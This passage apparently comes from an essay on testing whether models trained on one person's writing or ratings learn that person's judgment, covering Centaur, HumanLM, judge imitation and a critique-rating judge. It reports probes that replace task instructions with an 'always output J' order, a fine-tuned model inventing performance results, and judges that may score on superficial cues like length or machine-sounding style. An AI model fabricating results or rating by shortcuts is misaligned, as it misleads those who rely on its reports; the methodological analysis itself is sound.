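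Every pair of replies appears once with each criterion, so a model that ignores the criterion will get about half the items right, however well it recognizes polished prose. When the nine models weren't shown the criterion, they scored between 49 and 52 percent. When they were shown it, the smallest Llama 3 model scored 68 percent and GPT-4 Turbo scored 90 percent. A small preference model improved from 87 to 98.5 percent after fine-tuning on data of the same kind. People who checked 100 items agreed with the intended answers 97 percent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the items, which are fairly easy by design.

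The models did much worse when the criterion conflicted with their usual preferences. Pitis and colleagues took ordinary pairs of replies and told the models to rate the poor ones higher. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the original preferences fell from 85 to 31 percent, as it should have. A small Llama 3 model trained to follow instructions fell only from 88 to 87 percent, so the criterion had almost no effect on its ratings.

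These models were given the criterion in writing. A model of an individual has to learn that person's criteria from examples, so the developer can't test it by changing a written criterion. The developer can compare two people instead, by finding pairs on which two editors disagree, training one model on each editor's judgments, and checking whether the models disagree on the same pairs.

### What else could explain a good score

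One of four controls for interpreting any of these tests is a model trained in the same way on another editor's verdicts. The developer scores this model's verdicts against the first editor's. If it does almost as well as the model trained on the first editor's verdicts, both models have mostly learned what editors have in common.

Testing the base model shows how well it predicts the editor's decisions before being trained on them. A language model's original training data includes a great deal about good editing, so it may reject unsupported claims without training on any of this editor's decisions. The consensus baseline, which predicts what most people would say, is a similar check that needs no language model. It can be hard to beat because people agree about many things.

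As the last control, the developer puts a short written statement of the person's positions in the base model's prompt. If this works as well as fine-tuning on thousands of verdicts, the fine-tuned model may have learned little beyond what is in the statement. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo play five invented users, each with a written profile, and choose between replies as each user would. Their preference model matched 53 percent of these choices on average without a profile and 80 percent with the true one. It matched 76 percent with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from 32 of a user's choices. A written statement would probably work less well for a real person, because GPT-4 Turbo based the invented users' choices on their profiles.

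The statement should give the person's positions, because background facts may add very little. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gave models details such as a participant's age, gender, nationality and education before asking them to predict that participant's responses in psychology experiments. The benefit was negligible, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations.

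### Scoring against a person who is inconsistent

No model can predict every answer of a person who sometimes answers the same question differently. Researchers who build digital twins (language models that answer as a particular individual, based on rich data about them) often allow for this by dividing the model's accuracy by the person's test-retest agreement. The result, called normalized accuracy, can make a model look much better than it is.

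Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions and gives their usual answer to each one 90 percent of the time. Asked twice, they agree with themselves when they give the usual answer both times or the unusual answer both times:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Now suppose the consensus baseline predicts 70 percent of the person's answers and the model predicts 74 percent.

| | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by 0.82 | Points gained over consensus |
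|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus baseline | 70% | 0.85 | 0 |
| Model | 74% | 0.90 | 4 |
| Always predicting the person's usual answer | 90% | 1.10 | 20 |

A normalized accuracy of 0.90 overstates how much the model has learned about the person, because the consensus baseline, which uses no information about them, already gets 0.85. In raw accuracy, knowledge of the individual could add 20 points, from 70% to 90%, and the model has gained 4 of them. The consensus matches the person's usual answer on 75 out of 100 questions and the model matches it on 80, so the model has closed only a fifth of the gap.

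The last row also shows why test-retest agreement is not a true ceiling. Comparing two of the person's answers counts their inconsistency twice, because either answer could be the unusual one, while comparing a prediction with one answer counts it only once. A model that always predicted the usual answer would therefore be right 90 percent of the time and have a normalized accuracy above 1. Similarly, the ratings of Hoffman's Judge 15 matched a simple formula better than they matched the judge's own second attempt.

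The true ceiling depends on how the inconsistency is spread over the questions. Another person might answer 64 percent of the questions the same way every time and choose between two answers at random, with equal odds, on the other 36 percent. This person's test-retest agreement is also 82 percent, since the random answers agree half the time, but no model can predict more than 82 percent of their answers on average. From 82 percent agreement alone, we can infer only that the ceiling is between 82 and 90 percent. The model's 4 points are therefore between a fifth and a third of the possible gain. Narrowing this range requires asking the same questions more than twice. A change of mind between rounds also complicates the estimate, because it lowers the agreement without making the first-round answers harder to predict.

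### The dispute over Centaur

Researchers have argued over several of these tests in the case of Centaur, a model of human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *Centaur* (2024), which *Nature* published in July 2025. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur reads a transcript of a participant's session so far and predicts the next choice. It was trained on many people's choices rather than one person's, but it raises the same problem, since it could predict choices well without using the information the participants used.

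Centaur predicted the choices of held-out participants better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Marcel Binz and his colleagues also changed some of the tasks. He told The New York Times (2025) that they replaced the spaceship in a treasure hunt with a flying carpet. People carried their strategy over to the new story, and so did Centaur.

Critics suspected that Centaur was using people's earlier choices as a shortcut. People tend to repeat or alternate their answers, so their earlier choices help predict the next one, even for a model that knows nothing about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat the psychologists' models even when it wasn't given the task.

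Liu and Ding then tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had best captured human behavior. In one condition they deleted the instructions but left the description of what happened on each trial. In another they left only the participant's choices. In the third they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, regardless of the surrounding text.

Given only the choices, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two of the four tasks. With missing or misleading instructions, it beat them on all four and beat the original Llama model on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. They also found that it did significantly better with the intact text than in any of the altered conditions, so it was using at least some of the text they had removed.

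The test with the letter J is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. Centaur was trained to predict what participants did, and the real participants had never seen the order. The rest of the transcript still showed them pressing various keys, so it could be reasonable to predict that this participant would not obey it. Deleting the instructions is also a mild change if the trials make the task obvious. The condition with only choices is stronger evidence, because it shows that a model can beat the psychologists' models without any knowledge of the task, at least in two cases.

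Binz's team does not appear to have responded directly to this test. A Live Science reporter asked the team about it for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had no response by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in the same article, thought the critics had not refuted the wider program but had done enough "to shift the burden of proof". In their 2026 paper, Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted responses in new tasks better than its base model, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This is evidence against pure memorization of the training tasks, but a habit such as repeating one's last answer could also carry over to new tasks.

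Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a much broader version of the critics' test. They trained smaller models on Centaur's data and removed parts of the text step by step in 27 experiments. They measured the fraction of each model's advantage over random guessing that survived, where 1 means all of it, 0 means none and a negative number means the model did worse than guessing.

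| What the model sees | Advantage retained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No task instructions | 0.84 |
| Trials with their content masked, such as "a shape" for "a big black triangle" | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions had little effect, which agrees with Liu and Ding's result. But removing what participants saw on each trial and the feedback they got eliminated the models' advantage. Past choices were enough to preserve it on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average. The negative numbers suggest that the masked texts also confused the models, since a model that had only lost information could still match random guessing. The figures may therefore overstate how much the models normally rely on the content. They also come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't establish what Centaur itself does.

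Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, shuffling hardly affected the fine-tuned models' predictions, as it should, because the trials are independent. It did affect them in a task where each offer depends on the previous answer. The models therefore passed the kind of test that the editor's edited texts were meant to provide, which checks whether predictions change when something relevant changes, and only then.

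Another objection to Centaur, made in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), is that many different internal mechanisms can produce the same behavior, so Centaur's success doesn't show that it works like a mind. Hoffman made the same point about clinicians. The objection counts against treating Centaur as a theory of cognition, and Binz himself told The New York Times that Centaur doesn't offer one yet. It matters less for a copy of an editor, which has to use the editor's criteria but doesn't have to think the way the editor does.

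Tests outside the training data are better evidence of whether a model has the right criteria, and Centaur and its relatives did less well on them. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people commonly recall about seven (Kritik Bakis, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, 2025). Oh and Gobet compared their 14 fine-tuned models with the best base model in their study. All 14 predicted people's choices better than the base model did on the kinds of experiment they had trained on, but only three did so on 18 new experiments.

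## What does a model learn from one person's writing?

Most people leave far more writing than recorded verdicts. An editor may have kept no list of past decisions but have hundreds of published columns and thousands of letters to writers, so a developer who wants to train a model to imitate the editor will often start with these. Verdicts make up only a tiny fraction of the words in such writing.

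### Why next-word training favors the voice

When developers fine-tune a model on someone's prose, the model pays a penalty for every word it fails to predict. If the text consists of the words w1 to wn, and x is whatever the model sees first, such as the submission the editor was answering, the penalty is

−log₂ P(w1 | x) − log₂ P(w2 | x, w1) − … − log₂ P(wn | x, w1 … wn−1)

The loss is measured in bits. A word to which the model gave a probability of one half adds one bit, a word it gave one quarter adds two, and a word it gave a probability of one adds nothing. The formula doesn't weight words by importance, so "declined" adds no more than "the" if the model gave both the same probability.

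Suppose an editor writes 150-word letters, half accepting a piece and half rejecting one. A model that learns the editor's vocabulary and rhythm might lower its prediction loss by a tenth of a bit per word, or 15 bits per letter. Giving the model the verdict in advance would lower the loss by at most one bit per letter on average, because a yes-or-no answer with even odds contains one bit of information. This limit holds even though the verdict affects many words, because any competent model can predict the verdict after the first "unfortunately". If the reason for each rejection is one of eight equally common faults, also giving the model the reason in advance would lower the loss on that letter by another three bits.

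The voice is also easier to learn, because a model can pick it up from the letters alone but has to assess the submission to predict the verdict.

Next-word training also hides mistakes about the verdict. During training, the model predicts each word from the words the editor actually wrote before it. If a letter opens with "I'm afraid", the model can predict the polite regret that follows without identifying what was wrong with the piece. After training, the model has to write the opening itself, and if it chooses the wrong one, it may continue with a fluent letter in the editor's style that gives the wrong verdict.

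A model could still learn verdicts from prose. Predicting them better lowers the penalty, so with enough letters, training would keep pushing the model to do so. But one person's letters are limited, and a developer has to stop before the model starts memorizing them. The developer could also train on the verdicts alone, as with an expert's ratings, and then imitating the person's voice would not lower the penalty.

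### Passing for Daniel Dennett

In an early experiment, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, who wrote mostly about consciousness and the mind. The researchers asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers to each from the model without picking the best. Then 425 people tried to tell Dennett's answers from the model's.

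Random guessing among the five answers would be right 20 percent of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51 percent of the time and 302 readers of philosophy blogs 48 percent, while 98 people without that background did little better than chance. If the experts guessed at random whenever they didn't recognize Dennett's answer, they recognized it about 39 percent of the time. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's.

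A later paper from the same project, *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023), concludes that people can no longer reliably tell machine text from human text. This leaves open whether the model had learned Dennett's views. An expert might mistake a machine answer for Dennett's because it stated his position well, or because it sounded like him and the expert missed an argument he would have rejected. An expert might also recognize a machine answer by a clumsy sentence, even if Dennett would have agreed with the answer.

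Dennett himself could have separated these cases, but the guessing test measured only whether other people could pick out his answers. Anna Strasser told Vice that he appealed as a subject partly because, unlike Kant, he was alive to say what he thought of the generated answers (*In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*).

### Would a model that writes like a judge rule like one?

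In *JudgeMeNot*, Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026) tried to teach a model an individual's reasoning as well as their prose. They fine-tuned models on individual judges' Hebrew decisions in two stages. The model first learned to predict the next word in a judge's decisions, then learned from questions and answers that other language models had written from those decisions.

Papernotes' *JudgeMeNot*, an unofficial summary of the work, describes the second stage in more detail. One language model extracted single claims from the judge's reasoning and wrote a question for each claim to answer, and another checked the results. This produced about 62,000 claims with matching questions. They were used to train a small model with 4 billion parameters and a separate set of added weights for each judge.

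Razumenko and colleagues compared this method with other ways of personalizing a model on three tasks, including answering such questions. The two-stage training did best, and it made the output more similar to the judge's real text in wording, style and meaning. The researchers call the output "indistinguishable from the reasoning of human judges".

Razumenko and colleagues trained a classifier, a computer program, to sort real passages from generated ones and measured how often it was right. According to Papernotes, the program failed to distinguish them.

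| What the classifier had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One judge from another | 84.3% |
| A judge from the model before personalization | 70.3% |
| A judge from the model after the first stage only | 56.2% |
| A judge from the model after the second stage only | 49.6% |
| A judge from the model after both stages | 49.8% |

Chance is 50 percent, because the two answers are equally likely. The classifier could tell judges apart quite well, so the last row suggests that the model had learned something particular to each judge. But the second stage alone fooled the classifier just as completely, even though the two-stage model came closer to what the judges had written. A text can evidently pass as a judge's even when a closer match to what that judge said on the point is available.

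The similarity scores don't measure how the model would rule either. Suppose a judge writes a 100-word paragraph that ends "the appeal is dismissed", and the model writes the same paragraph but ends it with "allowed". The two paragraphs share 99 words and the same grammar. A measure of similarity in meaning would probably rate them as close too, since they discuss the same facts and law, even though a different side wins in each.

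Papernotes also lists as a limitation that its method works on single claims and doesn't model the reasoning of a whole case. A judge may accept five points for one side and two for the other, and still rule for the side with two because those points matter more. A model could reproduce all seven points in the judge's voice but weigh them incorrectly. To test this, researchers would need to give the model the files of new cases, without the decisions, and compare its rulings with the judge's.

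*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) predicted rulings without imitating anyone's prose. It used 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate, a matter on which French law gives judges great freedom. A language model extracted facts from each case, such as what each parent had asked for and whether either had been violent. Ordinary statistical models then used these facts to predict whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both.

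Zambrano trained a separate model for each of 13 judges, on a few hundred rulings apiece, and a general model on rulings by many other judges. The best individual model reached an F1 score of 92.85 percent, against 82.63 percent for the general model. (F1 combines how often a model is right when it predicts an outcome with how many of the cases with that outcome it finds.) The patterns the individual models learned did not transfer to other judges. A model can therefore learn how a judge tends to decide from far less material than it needs to learn to write fluent prose.

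One weakness is that the facts came from the published decisions. A judge who has decided to leave a child with the mother may describe the father's flat as cramped, which gives the model a hint about the outcome. The ruling would be harder to predict from the papers the parents filed.

Another drawback of written decisions as training data is that they may omit what influenced the judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. They varied how sympathetically the case materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court had followed precedent. In an earlier run of the experiment, sympathy had influenced professional judges but precedent had not. The reverse was true of GPT-4o, as it had been of students, and none of the prompts Posner and Saran tried made the model behave more like the judges.

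Eric Posner's explanation, in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, is that AI learns the "official story" of law from the formal reasoning in judicial opinions. GPT-4o is now an old model, and nobody had trained it on any one judge, but a judge who leans toward a sympathetic defendant is still unlikely to give that as the reason for a ruling. A model that learned such a judge's opinions perfectly would learn the stated reasons, so it would rule differently from the judge in exactly the cases where sympathy decides the outcome.

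### Training on inferred opinions

In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected public replies from six sources to study whether a model that learns to reproduce people's replies also comes to express the same opinions.

| Dataset | Replies | People | Number of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | YouTube comments on BBC and CNN videos | 10,900 | 43,273 |
| Book | Amazon book reviews | 209 | 40,136 |
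| Opinion | Reddit comments on personal disputes | 4,567 | 45,716 |
| Politics | Comments on political posts on Medium | 5,303 | 50,273 |
| Chat | Users' messages to AI assistants | 4,801 | 29,334 |
| Email | Emails from the energy company Enron | 399 | 7,577 |

For every dataset except Chat, the researchers sorted the original posts by date, trained on the earliest 90 percent, tested on the latest 8 percent, and used the rest for checks during training. The models were therefore tested on new posts by people whose earlier posts they had trained on. For Chat, the researchers split each conversation by turn and trained on the earliest 80 percent, so each test message continued a conversation whose earlier turns the model had already seen.

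A language model wrote a profile of each person's interests, values and way of writing, based on up to 20 of their earliest replies. The simulator saw this profile along with the new post, except for the chat users, who had no profiles. One simulator had to imitate many people, and in most of the datasets each person contributed fewer than 20 replies on average. Only the Amazon reviewers, with 192 reviews each, had a body of writing comparable to an editor's archive. The results are about imitation training on individuals' replies in general, and apply less directly to a model that learns from one prolific writer.

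Wu and colleagues started all their own methods from the same small model, Qwen3-8B. For imitation training, they fine-tuned it to predict the real replies word by word. In a variant, another language model first generated a train of thought that could have led to each reply, and Qwen3-8B learned to produce both the thoughts and the reply.

HumanLM, the paper's own method, uses six properties that can be inferred from a reply: the person's stance on the topic, beliefs, values, goal, emotion and way of communicating. During training, the simulator is given a new post and writes several guesses at a property, such as the person's stance. A second language model scores the guesses against the real reply, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring guesses more likely. The simulator also writes complete replies, each of which is scored. In the test, it reasons about what the person would think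 and feel before writing the reply.

The separate guesses are meant to show which part the simulator got wrong. With only one score for the whole reply, a reply with the right sympathy and the wrong stance may score the same as one with the right stance and no sympathy. Wu and colleagues also trained a version only on the score for the whole reply to measure how much the guesses added.

A language model scored each simulated reply against the real one. It picked out one to three key points in the real reply, rated from 0 to 1 how well the simulated reply conveyed each, and averaged the ratings. It then subtracted a penalty for irrelevant or contradictory material. For example, a reply with ratings of 0.8 and 0.4 and a penalty of 0.3 would score 0.3, or 30 on the 0–100 scale used here. The model rated each of the six properties in a similar way.

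| Method | Whole reply, average of six datasets | Stance, Reddit disputes | Communication, Reddit disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.5 | 38.8 | 16.2 |
| Imitation training | 6.5 | 22.7 | 7.9 |
| Imitation training with invented thoughts | 8.6 | 34.7 | 15.3 |
| Reward for the whole reply only, with reasoning | 10.4 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 | 49.9 | 20.4 |

Imitation training made the model worse. Wu and colleagues read the replies and found that the trained models copied users' tone well but wrote too much and often took the opposite side from the real person. The stance scores are mostly consistent with this. Imitation lowered them in the News, Book, Opinion and Politics data, but raised them slightly for emails, from 27.5 to 28.2, and for chats, from 4.1 to 5.4.

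The evidence that these models kept the tone is weaker than the evidence that they lost the opinions, because it rests on the researchers' own reading of the replies. The closest measure of tone is the communication score, which also covers how a message is built, and imitation training halved that score on the Reddit disputes. The drop may be due to overlong replies, since the scorer subtracts points for additional material.

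Some of the wrong opinions may also come from how imitation works rather than from ignorance of the person. Suppose 70 percent of commenters side with whoever posted the dispute, and two simulators know nothing about the individual commenter. One always sides with the poster and is right 70 percent of the time. The other sides with the poster in 70 percent of its replies and is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Next-word training pushes a model toward the second pattern because it rewards matching the frequencies in the data. Wu and colleagues generated the test replies with a setting that favors likely words, which would shrink this effect but probably not remove it.

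HumanLM's lead should also be discounted somewhat, because its training rewarded the kind of score that the test measured. The fairer comparison is with the version rewarded for the whole reply, which HumanLM still beats by 13.2 to 10.4. Wu and colleagues used different language models as scorers in training and in the test, and a third scorer ranked the methods in the same order on the political posts. But all three scorers may miss the same things.

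Even the best average score was only 13 out of 100. The scale is strict, and Wu and colleagues point out that people might not reproduce their own replies if they wrote them again. Without second replies from the same people, nobody can tell how high a perfect simulator could score.

They also ran a study with 111 people recruited online. The participants answered questions about their values and how they handle conflict, read a Reddit dispute from the test data, and wrote a reply of at least 40 words. They then saw three simulated replies in random order and rated from 1 to 10 how similar each was to their own.

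HumanLM's reply was the most similar for 41.4 percent of participants, against 30.6 percent for the base model with reasoning and 27.9 percent for the model rewarded for the whole reply. Its average rating was 6.5, and the differences from the other two models' ratings were both statistically significant. Participants said that HumanLM tended to match their stance and the considerations behind it, and left out side issues they did not care about. The advantage is real but modest, since three equally good models would each have won about a third of the time. The study did not include an imitation-trained model, so the finding that imitation loses people's opinions still depends on scores from language models.

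HumanLM also doesn't learn directly from a person's criteria. Someone who comments "bad idea" under a news story reveals a stance, but the scoring model has to infer the belief behind it. The simulator earns its reward when its guess is consistent with the comment, and several different beliefs may be consistent with the same two words.

### An analyst's attempt to copy his own judgment

Each of *HumanLM*'s simulators had to serve many people. *The Model Learned My Voice, Not My Judgment* (2026), from the CTO Advisor newsletter, describes a test on a single expert, its author Keith, who analyzes AI infrastructure. He wanted a model that reasoned about technology vendors as he does, and he built the test before he trained anything. It checked whether the model placed vendors in his framework as he would, whether it kept to the framework, and whether its answers were honest about gaps in its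 knowledge. It also compared the model's advice with the untuned base model's.

He fine-tuned a model on 563 training pairs drawn from his work. It learned his sentence rhythm, vocabulary and way of framing an argument well enough that a reader might have taken its output for his. But it could place a vendor where he never would have. On advisory questions judged against his published answers, the untuned model beat the two fine-tuned versions by 12 to 1 and 13 to 0.

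He then spent ten minutes writing one paragraph that stated his standing positions. Adding it to the prompt worked better than both rounds of fine-tuning on every group of measures in the test.

Besides the voice, fine-tuning taught the model one thing, which was to decline questions it could not answer. Forty examples of refusals were enough, though the model had previously invented winners of performance comparisons. This is consistent with training on next-word prediction. A refusal differs from an answer in nearly every word, so a model has to get the decision right to predict the words well. Putting a vendor in a different category may change only one word, so a model can predict most of the text correctly and still choose the wrong category.

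The lopsided scores are unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models had been equally good and the comparisons independent, the untuned one would have won 12 or more out of 13 about once in 600 tries. The experiment has more serious limits. It covers one person and one specialized subject, with 13 comparisons per round, and the same person wrote the training material and designed the test. The winning paragraph also listed positions, so a model could use it to match his verdicts on familiar questions without learning his reasons.

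It is also unclear why the tuned models lost. If fine-tuning had only failed to convey his judgment, they should have roughly matched the untuned models. They did worse, which suggests that training damaged something the base model could already do. The analyst saw direct signs of damage. One version made up performance results, and another got stuck repeating itself on open-ended questions, although the training penalty had looked fine in every round. The imitation-trained models in Wu and colleagues' experiment also did worse than their base model. Fine-tuning a model on the same amount of somebody else's writing would help separate the two explanations. If that model did just as badly, the training itself would be the cause, and we would learn little from the defeats about how hard this person's judgment is to learn.

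Training on a few hundred examples of the analyst's prose did not put his judgment into the model's weights. He concludes that expert judgment may not belong in weights at all and should sit in written rules and checks that people can read and correct, which is a broader claim than his experiment supports. HumanLM also changes a model's weights, and its replies matched people's stances better than the base model's did.

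## What does a model learn from one expert's ratings?

A model trained on an expert's ratings can learn to predict them from the style of the rated texts, if the good texts tend to be written differently from the bad ones. This is possible even though training doesn't reward the model for sounding like the expert.

### A dataset of rated critiques

Cooper and colleagues' dataset of conceptual arguments is a good case because one person supplied almost all the ratings. Each item pairs a text defending a position with a critique of it, on topics that include decision theory, ethics, AI safety and politics. The researchers chose to rate critiques because people who will never agree about free will can often agree on whether a particular objection works.

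That person was Emery Cooper, and five others also rated some of the critiques. Language models wrote 478 of the 951. Rating a short item took about 5 to 15 minutes and produced seven scores from 0 to 1:

- Centrality: how much the position depends on the claims that the critique attacks.
- Strength: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness: how much of what the critique says is true.
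- Clarity: how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning.
- Dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing to the argument.
- Single issue: whether it keeps to one objection.
- Overall: how good it is, all things considered.

A critique's overall score starts as its strength times its centrality, and the rater then adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors. For example, a critique that attacks an essential claim (centrality 1) and leaves it half as credible (strength 0.5) starts at 0.5.

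One position is that the following argument derives a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Another is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Cooper rated these critiques as follows:

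| | Objection to the first premise | Objection to the second premise |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first objection fails because whether someone holds a belief is a plain fact, whatever the belief is about. Two other raters gave nearly the same scores, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 overall. Tone doesn't distinguish the two critiques, since both are clear and open with the same sentence, but length would, because the good one is more than three times as long.

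In much of the dataset, style is more informative. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the team wrote, in a distinct style, are almost always strong. They suspect a model could score well "in meaningless ways" by picking up on such differences. Apart from some early ratings, the raters did not see where a critique came from, but they could often tell, so Cooper may have marked some critiques down for sounding like a machine. A model that learned to do the same would be copying Cooper's behavior, but the rating instructions don't allow marking critiques down for that reason.

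The researchers' main way to score a model is the weighted pairwise ranking error, which compares critiques of the same position. Suppose the expert gave critique i the overall rating r_i and critique j the lower rating r_j. The model's loss on the pair is

- 0 if it also rates i higher,
- r_i − r_j if it rates j higher,
- (r_i − r_j)/2 if it rates them equally.

The researchers average this error over the pairs for each position and then over positions. Putting the two Aunt Dahlia critiques in the wrong order counts as an error of 1.00, while reversing two critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 counts as only 0.02. Random ratings had an average error of 0.173, and the best model in the 2025 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5, had 0.080. Random ratings put half the pairs in the wrong order on average, so the average difference within a pair must be about 0.35. GPT-5's error was therefore a little under a quarter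 of the maximum possible.

### How closely the raters agree

Cooper and colleagues mostly compared people with one another using a different measure, a weighted average of the absolute differences between two sets of scores, with at least half the weight on the overall score. On the 209 critiques that both Caspar Oesterheld and Cooper rated, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's by 0.208. Two other colleagues, on smaller sets, differed from Cooper by 0.151 and 0.159. All three colleagues' scores predicted Cooper's better than the best model's did.

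The researchers also tested how much discussion would reduce disagreement between raters. Four people rated the same 52 critiques and two more rated some of them, all without seeing one another's scores. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements in meetings, and were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Before the discussion, each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by between 0.081 and 0.127. Afterwards, they differed by between 0.058 and 0.069, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. The final average includes each rater's own scores, which makes the human differences look slightly smaller than they should.

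Cooper also double-checked most of these ratings before seeing anyone else's, and this alone reduced the distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Much of Cooper's initial disagreement with the group therefore came from oversights, and a model trained on the first ratings would learn partly from those oversights.

Most of the large disagreements were about interpretation, such as what a position's conclusion was or how much credit to give a vague critique for being nearly right. Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. In one, the position is that poverty does not make people less free, because only other people's interference can do that. The critique is that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Three raters gave this critique between 0.70 and 0.78 overall, but Cooper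 gave it 0.35. They disagreed about how compelling the comparison is. A model that had learned Cooper's own judgment should give this critique a low score, whereas any competent judge should get the Aunt Dahlia critiques right.

### Training a judge on the ratings

In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), the team behind the dataset fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to predict the expert ratings. The model reads a position and a critique and gives a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. Because it assigns a probability p(d) to each digit d, the researchers can use the average of all ten instead of the likeliest one:

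s = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 9·p(9)

If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, its rating is 7.4. The rating is the same every time. Training requires only scores from the expert, whereas training a model to reason its way to a rating would have required written reasoning for every critique, which takes experts far longer to produce.

A model that only had to get the average right could rate a middling critique 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The researchers therefore trained it toward a bell curve centered on the expert's rating μ, where σ sets the width:

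q(d) ∝ exp(−(d − μ)² / 2σ²)

The penalty is −Σ q(d) log p(d), summed over the ten digits. If the expert's rating corresponds to a 7, a model that favors 6 or 8 gets a much smaller penalty than one that favors 1. This makes sense because the expert could easily have given a slightly different score.

The researchers split the data into training and test critiques in five different ways, and trained the judge on each training set for three passes. On all five test sets, the trained judge had a lower ranking error than the untrained one. Training closed about half the gap between the untrained judge and Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers prompted but did not train. They also trained for longer on one of the splits.

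| Ranking error on one split | Untrained | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer run used fewer critiques for training than the shorter one (262 compared with 343), but still cut the error by more than half. The analyst's 563 examples of prose had made his model's advice worse. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model can clearly learn something about an expert's verdicts from a few hundred ratings.

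Most of the improvement came from critiques that the expert considered very weak. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 model-written critiques and 42 human-written ones at 0.1 or lower. Before training, the judge gave scores of 0.9 or more to 29 percent of the model-written critiques and 10 percent of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them scores that high.

Those zeros show little on their own, because a judge could reach them by lowering all its scores. Lowering every score equally doesn't change the ranking error, so the judge must also have learned to order critiques better. But it could have done so by lowering scores only for critiques that sound machine-written. That would correct the order wherever a position has a weak model-written critique and a strong human-written one.

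The researchers could check this with their existing data by computing the error only on pairs whose critiques came from the same kind of source. If the judge also improved on pairs in which models wrote both critiques, it must have learned more than how to recognize machine prose.

### What the rewritten critiques rule out

The researchers also tested the trained judge on rewritten versions of the critiques. It still outperformed the untrained judge, and its ratings of the rewrites were very close to those of the originals. This is good evidence that it had not just memorized phrases from the training set.

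Stable ratings under paraphrase are weaker evidence that the judge responds to the arguments. Rewriting also barely changed the untrained judge's ratings, and that judge gave top scores to many worthless critiques. Whatever made it overrate them apparently persisted after the rewording, so a judge's ratings can be stable under paraphrase and still be badly wrong.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* acknowledges that superficial cues could survive paraphrasing. Length is the most worrying cue, because the team's own long critiques are nearly always strong. A useful control would be a simple formula that predicts the ratings from only a critique's length and whether a person or a model wrote it. If the formula's ranking error were close to the trained judge's, the judge's score would be poor evidence that it had learned to evaluate arguments.

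The Mandarin results are mixed. On two of the five splits, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on translated critiques. The researchers suggest that they stopped training too early. When they trained longer on one split, the judge did almost as well in Mandarin as in English, but it had already improved in Mandarin on that split after three passes. Nobody has shown that longer training helps on the two splits where the judge did worse.

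Small edits to the substance would test this more directly, as with the editor's submissions. The short Aunt Dahlia critique objects to Premise 1. Changing the 1 to a 2 would turn it into the beginning of a correct objection without changing its length or tone. A judge that follows the argument should then give it a higher score, though perhaps not 1.00, since the objection would still lack an explanation.

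### Cooper's standard or a shared one?

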